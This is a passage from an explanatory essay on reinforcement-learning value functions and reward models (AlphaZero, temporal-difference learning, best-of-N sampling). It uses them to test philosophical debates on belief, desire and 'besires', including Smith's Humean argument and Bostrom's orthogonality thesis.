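# Value functions and reward models: predictions of reward and approval that guide what an AI system does

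## Background: predictions, rewards, beliefs and desires

Machine-learning systems use value functions and reward models to put a number on how good something is. A value function gives the reward a system can expect from a given situation onward. A reward model is a network trained on human judgments to score an output by how much people would prefer it. Both resemble opinions about facts, and both also change what AI systems do. Philosophers have traditionally assigned these two roles to different states of mind, with beliefs keeping track of how things are and desires moving people to act.

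AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a number, v, that predicts the game's result. A loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. If the program would win 85 games in 100 from some position, draw 10 and lose 5, v should be 0.8. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between v and the actual result z, (z − v)².

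The program also uses v to help choose its moves. Before playing, it simulates many continuations, favouring moves that it has seldom tried, that the network rates as likely, and that lead to positions with a high v. It then tends to play the move it has visited most in simulation. AlphaZero relies heavily on these estimates. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and lost none of their 100 games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the training as a loop, in which games played with the help of the search are slightly better than the stored ones, replace the oldest of them, and become the data for the next round of fitting. AlphaZero's predictions therefore help to produce the games that are later used to correct them.

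Suppose someone asks a chatbot to explain a tax form. The language model drafts four answers, a reward model scores them 1.2, 0.3, 2.1 and −0.4, and the system sends the third. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, calls this procedure best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of drafts. The procedure leaves the language model unchanged, but developers also use such scores to train the model, either by selecting good answers as examples for further training or by using the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

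How good a reward model's score is depends on what it is used for. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, note that common benchmarks only compare answers to the same prompt, whereas selecting training data from a mixed pool also requires scores that are comparable across prompts. When they kept the top 30 percent of a pool, reward models that had learned each prompt's correct average rating selected better sets in every run than models that had learned scrambled averages or none. In one group of experiments, the model that ranked answers to the same prompt most accurately selected a worse set than the model with the correct averages. The phrase "how much people would like this answer" is therefore imprecise, because scores can put two answers in the right order and still be too high or too low for both.

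### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. The *agent* is whatever makes the choices, whether or not it has a mind. The *environment* is everything the agent cannot change at will, which can include the motors of its own body. At each step the agent is in a *state*, which is the part of the situation that affects what happens next. It takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, which is a single number.

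Picture a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its designers have set the reward at +1 for each can, −10 if the battery runs flat, and 0 otherwise. What the robot's learning method aims to increase is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later ones *discounted*:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here R is the reward at each step, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90 percent as much, and a reward two steps later counts for 81 percent.

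Suppose the battery is low and we look only three steps ahead. If the robot keeps searching, it finds a can on the first step, finds nothing on the second and runs out of power on the third, for a return of 1 + 0 − 8.1 = −7.1. If it drives to the charging dock, it gets no reward on the first step and finds one can on each of the next two, for a return of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Docking is therefore much better than searching, even though docking itself brings no reward.

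A *policy* is the rule or network that turns a state into an action. Once the policy is fixed, each state has an expected return under it, and the *value function* assigns that number to each state:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

The symbol π names the policy, and the right-hand side is the average return over everything that might happen from state s onward. A state's value depends on the policy, so a low battery is bad for a robot that never stops searching but harmless for one that docks in time. Any given robot and office has a definite value function, whether or not anyone has worked it out. A learning system contains a *value estimate*, an approximation that it builds from experience and that can be wrong. AlphaZero's v fits this scheme almost directly. The reward is zero until the game ends and then equals the result, so with no discounting the return from any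 position is the outcome of the game.

Rewards come first in one sense, because without them a value estimate would have nothing to predict. But value estimates matter more for choosing actions, since an agent that looked only at the next reward would never dock. Designers either write the reward function themselves or have a reward model learn it from people. Researchers count the computation of reward as part of the environment, even when it runs on the robot's own chip, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to rewrite it at will. The reward function, or the body of human judgments behind a reward model, is an *external objective* in the sense that the value estimate is judged against it and does not determine it.

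In modern systems the policy, the value estimate and the reward model are usually *neural networks*, which are large formulas with many adjustable numbers called weights. During *training*, an algorithm gradually changes the weights to reduce some error or raise some reward. During *deployment*, people use the result, usually with the weights fixed. What it means to say that a number "drives" behaviour depends on the phase in which the number is used. AlphaZero uses its value estimate during training and again in every match. A reward model that supplied the reward in training a chatbot is usually not used in deployment, so it affects the chatbot's behaviour only through the weights it helped to shape. In best-of-N sampling, however, the reward model is used during deployment to choose among candidate answers.

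### Belief, desire and direction of fit

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She will typically make herself a cup, or at least feel an urge to. She will find the thought of tea pleasant, and her mind will keep going back to it. Nora presumably also has a belief, for example that there is tea in the tin. If she opens the tin and finds it empty, she will stop believing this but still want tea, perhaps more than before.

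According to the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. But an example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe shows that this disposition is not enough for desire. A tennis player who does not want to double-fault believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault, and the belief makes the player nervous enough to serve that way. So the fact that changing a number in a program changes what the program does is not enough to show that the number is anything like a desire.

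Philosophers also distinguish *intrinsic desires*, for things people want for their own sake, from *derived* desires, more commonly called instrumental, for things people want because they lead to something else. Nora, for example, wants the kettle to boil only because she wants tea. Many desires are mixed. A father, for example, wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would sleep badly otherwise. If anything in the can-collecting robot resembles wanting to be at the dock, it is presumably derived, since the dock matters only for the cans the robot collects afterward.

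The usual way to distinguish belief from desire goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. Suppose that both lists include "butter" but the basket holds margarine. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the example, the detective fixes the mismatch by changing his list, whereas the shopper has to go back for the butter. Philosophers now call this a difference in *direction of fit*. Beliefs, like the detective's list, should change to match the world, while desires are like the shopper's list, which he uses to change the world. The two lists may be identical, so nobody could tell which is which by reading them. Likewise, a figure like 0.8 in a chess program has no direction of fit until one knows what happens when it doesn't match the game.

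Philosophers dispute what the direction-of-fit metaphor literally means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia sees little sign of a consensus. Some take it as a claim about whether the belief or the world ought to change when the two don't match. Others take it as a causal claim, that the world tends to cause true beliefs, while desires tend to cause a world that fulfils them. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* puts it in terms of function, so that beliefs are for representing things accurately and desires are for having effects. The choice of reading matters for machines. On the causal reading, AlphaZero's v seems to have both directions at once, since results move v toward the truth and v steers play toward positions where it is high. On the first reading, v looks more like the detective's list, because when v is 0.8 and the program loses, the training rule corrects v.

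### The Humean theory and the question for machines

David Hume wrote in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Its modern descendant, the *Humean theory of motivation*, holds that action always needs a desire, and that no belief can supply or replace it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) illustrates the theory's appeal with an example. Someone may be sure that an antibiotic cures a certain infection without being moved to take it. If she also believes she has the infection and wants to be cured, she takes the antibiotic.

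Holton notes in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation* that the Humean theory began as the thought that beliefs are not sufficient to move an agent and developed into the stronger claim that desires are necessary. Sinhababu (2009) defends a version in which people act on a desire together with a belief about how to get what they desire, and reasoning can give them a new desire only if it starts from one they already have. Without the second claim, Sinhababu argues, reason could create and remove desires by itself, and would seem to rule the passions more than serve them.

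Humeanism is probably still the majority view, though prominent philosophers including Thomas Nagel, John McDowell, Jonathan Dancy and T. M. Scanlon reject it. They disagree with it mostly about moral beliefs. Some opponents hold that believing it is right to keep a promise motivates a person directly. Others hold that the belief first produces a desire, and the two then motivate the person together. A more radical possibility is the *besire*, a single state that tracks a fact as a belief does and motivates as a desire does.

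The systems described above are an unusual test case for this dispute because engineers can say exactly what a value estimate or a reward model learned from and where its output goes. Training fits this state to facts about return or approval, and the state then drives action. It could be a single state that serves as both belief and desire, or a belief that a separate objective uses to guide action. Which it is depends on whether evidence revises the state, whether the state moves the system to act, whether it could play one role without the other, and whether it drives action by itself or only through the separate objective.

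Chess websites often show spectators a computer's estimate of who is winning. That estimate doesn't affect the game, but a similar one inside AlphaZero's search helps determine which moves it plays. A Humean will say that the search rule, which favors high numbers over low ones, serves as the desire, and that the estimate only informs it. That may be right, but AlphaZero's designers trained the estimate for use in that search, and it is not obvious that a bare preference for high numbers counts as a desire in its own right.

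The question matters in practice for AI because the answer affects whether engineers would have to change the predictions of a system that pursues the wrong thing, or the objective behind them. It also bears on a well-known argument about advanced AI. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) proposes the *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. One objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent system would be bound to acquire certain beliefs, for instance about what is good, and that these beliefs would necessarily produce certain motives. Bostrom compares the thesis with the Humean theory because the theory would block this objection by denying that any belief can necessarily produce a motive.

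Bostrom writes that the thesis "can draw support from the Humean theory of motivation" but "does not presuppose it". He gives three ways it could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced. High intelligence might not involve acquiring any of the beliefs that motivate by themselves. Or it might be possible to build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire, and still have it pursue any goal.

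A besire inside an AI system would therefore not be enough to refute the orthogonality thesis. Every sufficiently intelligent system would have to acquire it, and it would have to pull them toward particular goals so strongly that no other motive could outweigh it. Value estimates are poor candidates because what they predict depends on the reward. Two chess programs, one rewarded for winning and the other for losing, could both estimate their returns perfectly and still play for opposite results.

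## What a besire is and how to test for one

The philosopher J. E. J. Altham coined the word "besire" in 1986, in an essay on emotivism, the view that moral statements express attitudes rather than describe facts. Philosophers have since used the word to explain how moral judgments can resemble both beliefs and desires. Edwards (2011), in *The Many Faces of Besire Theory*, gives the example of someone who judges that she ought to give money to Oxfam. Her judgment rests on what she knows about poverty, her own finances and the charity's work, and she could be wrong, so it looks like a belief. But it also seems to move her to give, as a desire would, and if it didn't, we might wonder whether she meant it.

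If Hume was right, no belief can move someone to act by itself. *The indifference argument* (Zangwill, 2008) therefore describes motivation as a problem for anyone who takes moral judgments to be beliefs. Michael Smith is the leading modern defender of the Humean theory. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), thirty years after his book on the subject, he still regards this as the central problem of metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are. The problem is that three claims seem hard to hold together: that morality is objective, that judging something right has some necessary connection with being moved to do it, and that Hume was right about motivation.

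Defenders of besires reject the claim about Hume. A besire represents something as being the case, so it can be true or false, and evidence should be able to change it. It also inclines its owner to act without any further desire. And it has to be a single state. Zangwill, whom Edwards quotes, says besires are not "gerrymandered mereological sums of two states", meaning bundles of a belief and a desire that could each occur without the other.

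### States that are easy to mistake for besires

Someone who comes to believe that the building is on fire will at once want to get out, warn others and call the fire service. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, uses this example to show that a Humean can accept a link between belief and motive so quick and strong that the person could hardly break it. But the belief and the motive are still two states, so they are not a besire, and the link depends on her wanting herself and others to stay alive. A besire also differs from what David Lewis called desire as belief, the proposal that how much a person wants something equals how strongly she believes it to be good.

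A belief and a desire might also always occur together in a perfectly virtuous person. She never judges that she should help without being moved to help, which could suggest that she has one state where the rest of us have two. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, reports Smith's answer that such a person is "a regular believer and desirer after all". Being virtuous already involves having certain desires, which explains why her judgments and motives go together.

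Besires are most closely related to pushmi-pullyu representations, which Millikan (1995) named after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks come running. The call is descriptive because it does its job only if there is food, and directive because its job is to bring the chicks over. Millikan assumes that the call leads straight to running, without a chick first forming a belief that there is food, consulting a desire to eat and inferring that it should go. A honeybee's dance also does both, showing other bees where the nectar is and where to fly.

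Millikan argues that pushmi-pullyu representations are more primitive than pure descriptions or pure directions, and not simply a combination of the two. A creature can use a pure description only if it can combine it with a goal, and a pure direction only if it can combine it with facts. Chicks can use pushmi-pullyu representations without being able to do either. People have ordinary beliefs and desires, and they can argue about whether helping is right and change their minds. Philosophers introduced besires to explain people's judgments, so a Humean about human action could agree that bees have pushmi-pullyu representations.

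The two ideas are also defined differently. Millikan's definition depends on function, which is roughly the effect that explains why hens go on calling and chicks go on responding. Even if a chick kept running to a hen that had called falsely fifty times, the call would still have its descriptive function. A besire must meet a stricter standard, because its belief side is supposed to respond to evidence. Bees may also be less simple than the example suggests. Millikan notes that a bee ignores a dance that points to a place where she has found a large body of water, so what she has learned can block her response.

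### Smith's argument against besires

Smith set out the best-known argument against besires in a 1987 article, "The Humean Theory of Motivation", and again in the 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. In Bromwich's presentation it goes roughly like this:

1. To have a reason that moves you to act is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. Only desires are states that the world must fit.
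4. So anyone with a reason that moves them to act has a desire.

A defender of besires will reject the third step and say that some beliefs are also states that the world must fit. Smith supports the third step with a causal reading of direction of fit, on which a belief that p tends to disappear when the person perceives that not-p, while a desire that p tends to last even then and disposes the person to bring p about.

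When Nora finds the tea tin empty, she stops believing that there is tea in it but may well go on wanting there to be. A besire that there is tea in the tin would have to tend both to disappear and to survive when she finds it empty, which Smith calls "plain incoherent".

The argument that a besire would have to vanish and persist at once assumes that both halves of the besire concern the same p, but in moral besires they need not. Law credits Margaret Little with a version of this reply, on which one state has two contents, each with its own direction of fit. Someone who judges that helping is right has a state that is belief-like toward "helping is right" and desire-like toward helping. Bromwich makes the same point about the belief that adultery is wrong. A decisive argument that adultery isn't wrong would remove the belief, but the belief disposes people to be faithful, not to make adultery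 wrong.

### Whether judgment and motive can come apart

The reply saves besires from contradiction, but Smith has another objection. If the state has a belief-like side and a desire-like side with different contents, it seems that someone could have one without the other. A defender of besires has to claim, in Smith's words, "that the two cannot be pulled apart, not even modally", which means not in any possible case. Smith thinks ordinary life refutes this. Following the philosopher Michael Stocker, Smith says that various sorts of depression "can leave someone's evaluative outlook intact while removing their motivations altogether". A depressed woman may still think, as she did last month, that she ought to ring a lonely friend, but no longer feel any pull to do it. If this is possible, her judgment and her motive were separate states even when she had both.

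Bromwich replies that Smith asserts this without arguing for it. We observe only that depressed people say they still accept such judgments. Their illness may have damaged their judgment as well as their motivation, and clinical studies do find that depressed people think irrationally and take an unduly bleak view of themselves, their surroundings and the future. But a person with a bleak view of the future may well still judge that she ought to ring a friend, and blame herself harshly for not doing it. The studies do more to weaken Smith's claim that he is reporting an obvious fact than to support the idea that depressed people stop making such judgments.

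The amoralist is another difficult case, like depression. An amoralist seems to understand that stealing is wrong but doesn't care. Bromwich again replies that the person may not fully believe or understand the judgment. The case is also a problem for Smith, who accepts a looser connection between moral judgment and motivation. He allows exceptions for people who are in some way practically irrational, but an amoralist can appear entirely rational.

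A defender of besires could instead say that the depressed person still has the motivating disposition, but the illness keeps it from showing. Bromwich says something like this about belief in general, comparing it to a fragile glass that survives a fall onto a foamy surface. But this defence could explain away almost any case. If someone never again acts on a judgment and we still credit her with an intact besire, it is hard to see what could count as evidence that the judgment and the motivation are two separate states.

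Zangwill also argues against besires using changes in motivation milder than those in depression. Edwards gives the example of John, who sees a billboard about poverty in Haiti on Tuesday and feels strongly that he should donate. His phone is dead, so he decides to do it on Wednesday. That day he makes the same judgment but feels only slightly inclined to give. According to Zangwill, the simplest explanation is that the judgment stayed the same while a separate desire faded.

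Edwards replies that Zangwill has attacked only one kind of besire. By "besire", a theorist might mean a state that is both a belief and a desire, a special belief that motivates without a desire, a special desire that represents facts, or a state that is neither a belief nor a desire, such as an emotion. Pity might be an example of the last kind, since it presents someone as pitiful and also motivates us. Edwards says that John's change of mood is no objection if besires are special beliefs that motivate only sometimes.

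The classification is useful because an objection to one of these ideas may not apply to the others. But it doesn't answer Zangwill's objection to besires. Something has to explain why John's belief moves him more on Tuesday than on Wednesday, and if the explanation is another state that comes and goes, a Humean will say that state is the desire. Edwards's definition is also loose enough to include ordinary beliefs that motivate with help from another state.

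Edwards also discusses Simon Blackburn's objection that besires would make certain moral criticisms impossible. In his example, some boys at a boarding school tease a newcomer. We want to say that they noticed his shyness correctly but responded to it badly, and apparently we can't if noticing and responding are one state. Edwards answers that a teacher could still ask the boys what they noticed and then criticise their attitude to it, as long as we can distinguish the two sides of the state. That seems right, since we can tell the two sides of a coin apart even though we can't separate them. But presumably other boys notice the same shyness and are kind. A defender of besires then has to say that the kind boys see something different, which is possible but much less obvious.

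### Do beliefs and desires behave as Smith says?

Smith's argument depends on a general rule about what happens to beliefs and desires when they appear not to match the world. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that the rule gets ordinary cases wrong. Fred is sure that it won't rain, and he remains sure even after he sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain. Jim believes that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance to the contrary would change his mind. By Smith's rule, these states look more like desires than beliefs. Sue supports whichever football team has been winning lately, so her desire for the 49ers to do well disappears when they start to lose. By the same rule, she doesn't really want them to win.

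It might help to say that a belief only *tends* to disappear, as sugar tends to dissolve although it won't in saturated water. Law replies that some beliefs don't even have the tendency. Suppose you measure two lines, find them equal, and then add the arrowheads that create the Müller-Lyer illusion. One line now looks longer, but your belief that they are equal has no tendency to disappear. Sobel and Copp make the same point about experienced drivers, who see what look like puddles on a hot road and have no inclination to think the road is wet.

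Smith's explanation of belief would be circular if it said that a belief tends to disappear when the person *accepts* that it is false, because accepting that it is false means believing that it is false. Sobel and Copp show that this dilemma is hard to avoid. The person may dismiss a mere appearance that the belief is false, but if the person takes the appearance as evidence, the explanation already includes a belief.

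Some philosophers therefore prefer the normative reading of direction of fit, and *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) defends a version of it. Sobel and Copp doubt that such rules can be basic. We say that beliefs should fit the facts because beliefs are already the kind of state that can be true, just as we call a killing a murder partly because of non-moral facts about it. Law raises a different problem for Humeans who accept the normative reading. Suppose someone offers you a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the wall, and you manage it. You then have evidence against the belief and a financial reason to keep it. One state with one content is subject to two kinds of "ought", one against holding it and one for holding it, without contradiction. This shows that the norms of belief and desire could apply to the same state, but not that they ever do, since being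 paid to believe that the pixies are marching is not the same as wanting them to march.

*A State of Besire* (2021) proposes hope as a besire from outside morality. A self-published novelist who has sold 20 copies may hope to win the Nobel Prize. His hope can survive strong evidence that he won't win, as a desire can, but he will tend to lose it once the committee announces another winner, as he would lose a belief. If belief-like states tend to give way to contrary evidence and desire-like states tend to persist despite it, one state can do both by persisting until the evidence is conclusive.

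This avoids Smith's contradiction, but Fred's belief about the rain also persists despite strong evidence, and nobody would call it a hope or a desire. *A State of Besire* also argues that hope is more than a belief plus a desire. Vera and Alex each have a lottery ticket, think that winning is possible but unlikely, and want to win. Only Alex hopes to, and he keeps imagining what he would buy. A Humean can reply that Alex wants it more, or wants it in a fuller sense. Nora's desire for tea also included recurring pleasant thoughts.

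These objections leave Smith with less than he wanted. Sobel and Copp conclude that direction of fit may be no more than a helpful metaphor, but they don't conclude that beliefs and desires are the same. The two may still differ in a broad range of roles, such as their role in inference. The circularity that Sobel and Copp found is also more of a problem for defining belief than for investigating a particular case. A doctor who wants to know whether a patient's fear of poisoning responds to evidence can first find out what the patient accepts as evidence, without needing a theory of belief.

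### Four tests

To test whether a state is a besire, we can start with *tracking*, which means that evidence revises the state. The creature has to take the evidence seriously, and the general pattern matters more than a single exception. In *A State of Besire*, Brown expects a raise until his boss tells him that he won't get one, so his expectation passes the test. Wanting cake fails because, as Law observes, finding that you have none is no reason to stop wanting some. Jim's belief about 2 + 2 is hard to assess with this test because no evidence could count against it, although evidence of a sort, such as a teacher's correction, might have changed it when he was first learning to add.

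A state passes *steering* if it moves the creature it is part of, so that changing the state would change what the creature does in a suitable way. A bee that follows a dance flies where the dance points, and would fly elsewhere if the dance pointed elsewhere. A passenger's belief that the train seats are green fails if it makes no difference to anything the passenger does. This test is easy to pass. The nervous tennis player's belief about what would cause a double fault also moves the player, and we have already seen that this belief is not a desire to double-fault. "Suitable" is meant to exclude such cases, but it is hard to say exactly what it covers.

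*Unity* comes from Smith's requirement that a besire's belief-like and desire-like sides can't exist separately. The belief that a building is on fire fails this test, because the same belief leads a resident to leave and a firefighter to go in. If Millikan is right about chicks, their response to the hen's call passes, because the chick has no state that registers "food over there" and needs a separate motive to produce action.

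If unity means that the two roles could not be separated in any possible creature, perhaps nothing passes this test. Millikan cites evidence that imagining a movement and making it involve some of the same brain area, and a suggestion that we imagine without moving by inhibiting the usual connections to the muscles. A Humean may say that if something can block the connection, there were two things to connect. On a looser reading, it is enough that one state does both jobs in the creature as it normally works, and no separate state does either. If the depressed person's judgment really is intact, her case is decisive against unity on the strict reading, but on the looser one it may show only that the state can break.

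The last test, *independence*, is whether a state can move us on its own. The belief in Millikan's example, that an umbrella is in the hall closet, clearly fails, since it sends me to the closet only because I want to stay dry. Millikan also mentions a baby that researchers saw copying facial expressions, such as a stuck-out tongue, when it was forty minutes old. Millikan speculates that the baby's picture of what the other person is doing also directs what the baby does. If so, that picture may pass, since it presumably needs no prior wish to imitate. We would need to know more about the chicks. If they ran to the call just as readily when full, the call would seem to move them by itself, but if only hungry chicks came, hunger would be at least part of what moved them.

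Opponents of Hume who think that moral beliefs motivate people directly will say that such beliefs pass the test. Bromwich goes further and argues that all beliefs have motivating power of their own. In Bromwich's example, Margot supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered, but she shakes her head when a colleague asks whether she knew this, and she is not surprised to read that it is false. We would doubt that she believes it, so believing something seems to include being disposed to act as if it were true. But Bromwich has to add that Margot has no desire to be dishonest or submissive, and a Humean will point out that what she does with her belief evidently depends on what she wants.

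Humeans can also make the test impossible to pass by defining a desire as anything that gets a person to act. Every action would then have a desire behind it, according to MIT OpenCourseWare notes on Smith's article. A fair test needs some other way to identify the supposed desire. For example, we could check whether it can change or disappear while the judgment stays the same, and whether the judgment then still moves the person.

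Philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether a besire must pass independence. On the strict reading of unity it must, because if a separate desire supplied the force, removing that desire would leave a state that tracks the facts but moves no one. The looser reading doesn't require this. Nora's desire for the kettle to boil gets all its force from her desire for tea, and we still call it a desire, so a state that gets its force in the same way might still be a derived besire. Only a besire that passes independence would show that Hume was wrong, because Humeans can accept a derived one. They have always said that beliefs move us with the help of desires.

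## Value functions: how predictions of return are learned and used

Value estimates are a convenient first case for the four tests because engineers can inspect every step from evidence to action. The rule that fits an estimate to experience is relevant to tracking, and the path from the estimate to the system's behaviour to steering. That path differs considerably between systems, and in some it exists only during training.

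### State values and action values

Researchers call the number that a value function assigns to a state a *state value*. An *action value* is the average return when the system first takes some particular action a in state s, whatever the policy π would have done, and follows π only afterwards:

$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a\,]$$

When the can-collecting robot's battery is low, its state has one value, but docking and searching have separate action values. Suppose the returns worked out earlier, 1.71 for docking and −7.1 for searching, were the true averages. If the robot's policy docks nine times in ten, the state value is 0.9 × 1.71 + 0.1 × (−7.1), or about 0.83.

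The robot can't choose an action from the state value of 0.83 alone. It needs either the two action values or a way to predict where each action leads, so that it can compare the resulting states. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, introduces action values for this reason. A chess program can use state values because it knows the rules and can work out the position after each move, but a robot in an unfamiliar office usually can't predict the results of its actions.

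Both kinds of value have a property that makes them learnable. The return from now on is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step on, so G<sub>t</sub> = R<sub>t+1</sub> + γG<sub>t+1</sub>. Taking the average of both sides gives the *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who worked on such problems in the 1950s:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v_\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\,]$$

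The value of a state therefore depends on the rest of the future only through the value of the state that comes next. A similar equation holds for the best possible policy, with the average over the policy's actions replaced by the best action:

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v_*(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a\,]$$

A corridor has three rooms, A, B and C, with an exit after C. The system always walks forward. It receives a reward of 1 on leaving C and nothing anywhere else, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Nothing follows the exit, so C is worth 1. B is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and A is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Leaving A earns no reward, but A still has value because it leads to the reward at C. Bista's textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts confusing reward with value first in a list of practical pitfalls.

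### Learning from the next prediction

We could solve the corridor backwards because we knew where the reward was. A learning system has to find the values by walking. Write V for its estimates. If they were right, V(s) would on average equal r + γV(s′), where r is the reward the system has just received and s′ is the state it has just entered. The gap between the two is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, and the system moves its old estimate some fraction α of the way toward closing it:

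$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

With α at 0.5, each update closes half the gap. All the estimates start at 0. On the first pass, the system receives nothing on leaving A or B, and the next state's estimate is 0 each time, so V(A) and V(B) stay at 0. On leaving C it receives 1, and V(C) rises to 0.5. On the second pass, V(B) rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 because V(C) is now 0.5. V(A) rises only on the third pass, because V(B) is still 0 when the system updates V(A) on the second.

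| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After pass 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Value approached | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

V(A) rises even though the system has never received a reward on leaving A, because the update is based on another estimate, V(B). Researchers call updating one estimate from another *bootstrapping*.

*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) was the first paper to treat temporal-difference learning as a general way of learning to predict, and it proved that the method works in some simple cases. Sutton credits Ian Witten with proposing in 1977 to use this kind of difference to correct predictions of a discounted sum, and traces the basic idea to the checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959.

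Sutton's example is a forecaster who estimates every day how likely it is to rain on Saturday. On Monday the forecaster gives a 50 percent chance, and on Tuesday 75 percent. The conventional way to learn is to wait until Saturday and then correct the whole week's forecasts based on whether it rained. A TD method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is in. Sutton also describes a family of methods between the two, called TD(λ), in which each new discrepancy corrects earlier predictions as well as the latest one. The weight of the correction is multiplied by λ for every step back. When λ is 0, only the latest prediction changes, as in the corridor, and when λ is 1, the corrections add up to those of the conventional method.

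Waiting for the outcome would work better in the corridor. If the system remembered each walk and moved all three estimates halfway to the returns that followed, three passes would bring V(A) to 0.71 instead of 0.10. The TD method works better when luck affects the outcome. Suppose a chess player reaches an unfamiliar position that leads to a familiar one, from which she has lost nine games in ten. This time her opponent blunders and she wins. If she learns only from the outcome, she will think well of the unfamiliar position. Learning from her existing estimate of the familiar position would instead make her think badly of the unfamiliar one, which is probably right.

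Sutton proved a precise version of this for predictors that add up weighted features. When trained repeatedly on the same finite set of experiences, the conventional method arrives at the predictions that best fit the observed outcomes. TD(0) arrives at the predictions that would be exactly right if each state led to the others as often as it did in those experiences, so it uses the order of events as well as their results.

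Samuel's checkers program shows what can go wrong when estimates are learned mostly from other estimates. The program adjusted its evaluation of each position toward its evaluation of a later one, but it had no rule that a win must count as good and a loss as bad. Giving every position the same value would have satisfied the adjustment rule. Samuel made this less likely, but still possible, by including a fixed term for having more pieces than the opponent. He reported that the program sometimes got worse during long periods of self-play, and that setting its largest weight back to zero usually got it improving again. Sutton suggests that the program had drifted toward evaluations that changed little from move to move and had little to do with winning.

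A value estimate of this kind passes the tracking test while learning is on, as long as rewards enter the process at some point. Learning from other estimates doesn't count against it, since people also revise beliefs based on other beliefs. But agreement among the estimates is not evidence that any of them is true.

### The fact that a value estimate tracks

When V(A) settles at 0.81, it correctly gives the expected return from A in this corridor, with this reward and discount, for a system that always walks forward. If the policy changes so that the system turns back from B to A half the time, the value of C is still 1, but the Bellman equations for the other two rooms become v(B) = 0.45 + 0.45 v(A) and v(A) = 0.9 v(B). Solving them gives about 0.76 for B and 0.68 for A. The estimate of 0.81 for A is therefore wrong under the new policy, even though the corridor, reward and discount are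 the same.

A value estimate is partly a forecast of the system's own behaviour, and in most systems it also helps to shape that behaviour. Whether it rains, by contrast, doesn't depend on what a weather forecaster does or predicts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TPPO*, a paper on training language models to reason, that the target of the value estimate changes every time training changes the policy. The estimate therefore keeps lagging behind a target that it has helped to change.

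This may not make the estimate any less like a belief. A smoker can have an ordinary belief about how long she is likely to live, even though the truth depends on whether she keeps smoking and the belief may lead her to stop. For a particular policy, there is a definite expected return, and experience is evidence about it.

A more serious worry is that value estimates might make themselves true, but on the whole they don't. When Nora says that she is going to have tea, her statement may be correct only because she then makes some. A value estimate that worked this way would be more like the shopper's list than the detective's. AlphaZero's search steers the game toward positions with high estimates, but this doesn't make those positions any better. The estimate represents how good a position is and promotes reaching it. In this respect it resembles the moral besires described in Little's reply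 to Smith, which are belief-like toward one content and desire-like toward another.

Because estimates influence what a system does, a wrong estimate can still go uncorrected. For example, a system might face two doors in a hallway. The left door leads to a reward of 5 and the right door to a reward of 1, but the system starts with an estimate of −1 for the left. If it always takes the door with the higher estimate, it will take the right door forever and never discover its error. Its estimate for the hallway will settle at 1, which is the correct value for a system that behaves this way. To avoid this problem, designers make learning systems try some actions at random. Someone who never eats olives because she is sure she hates them is in the same position as the system without random trials. We would say that her belief is poorly tested, and the same seems true of the system's estimate.

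### When the value is a probability of success

Value estimates are most like beliefs when the only reward comes at the end and is 1 for success or 0 for failure. For example, a language model might write out the solution to a mathematics problem and receive 1 if the final answer is correct. The state is the problem and the text so far, and each action is the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. With no discounting, the return is always 1 or 0, so its average is the probability that this model, continuing from this text, will get the answer right.

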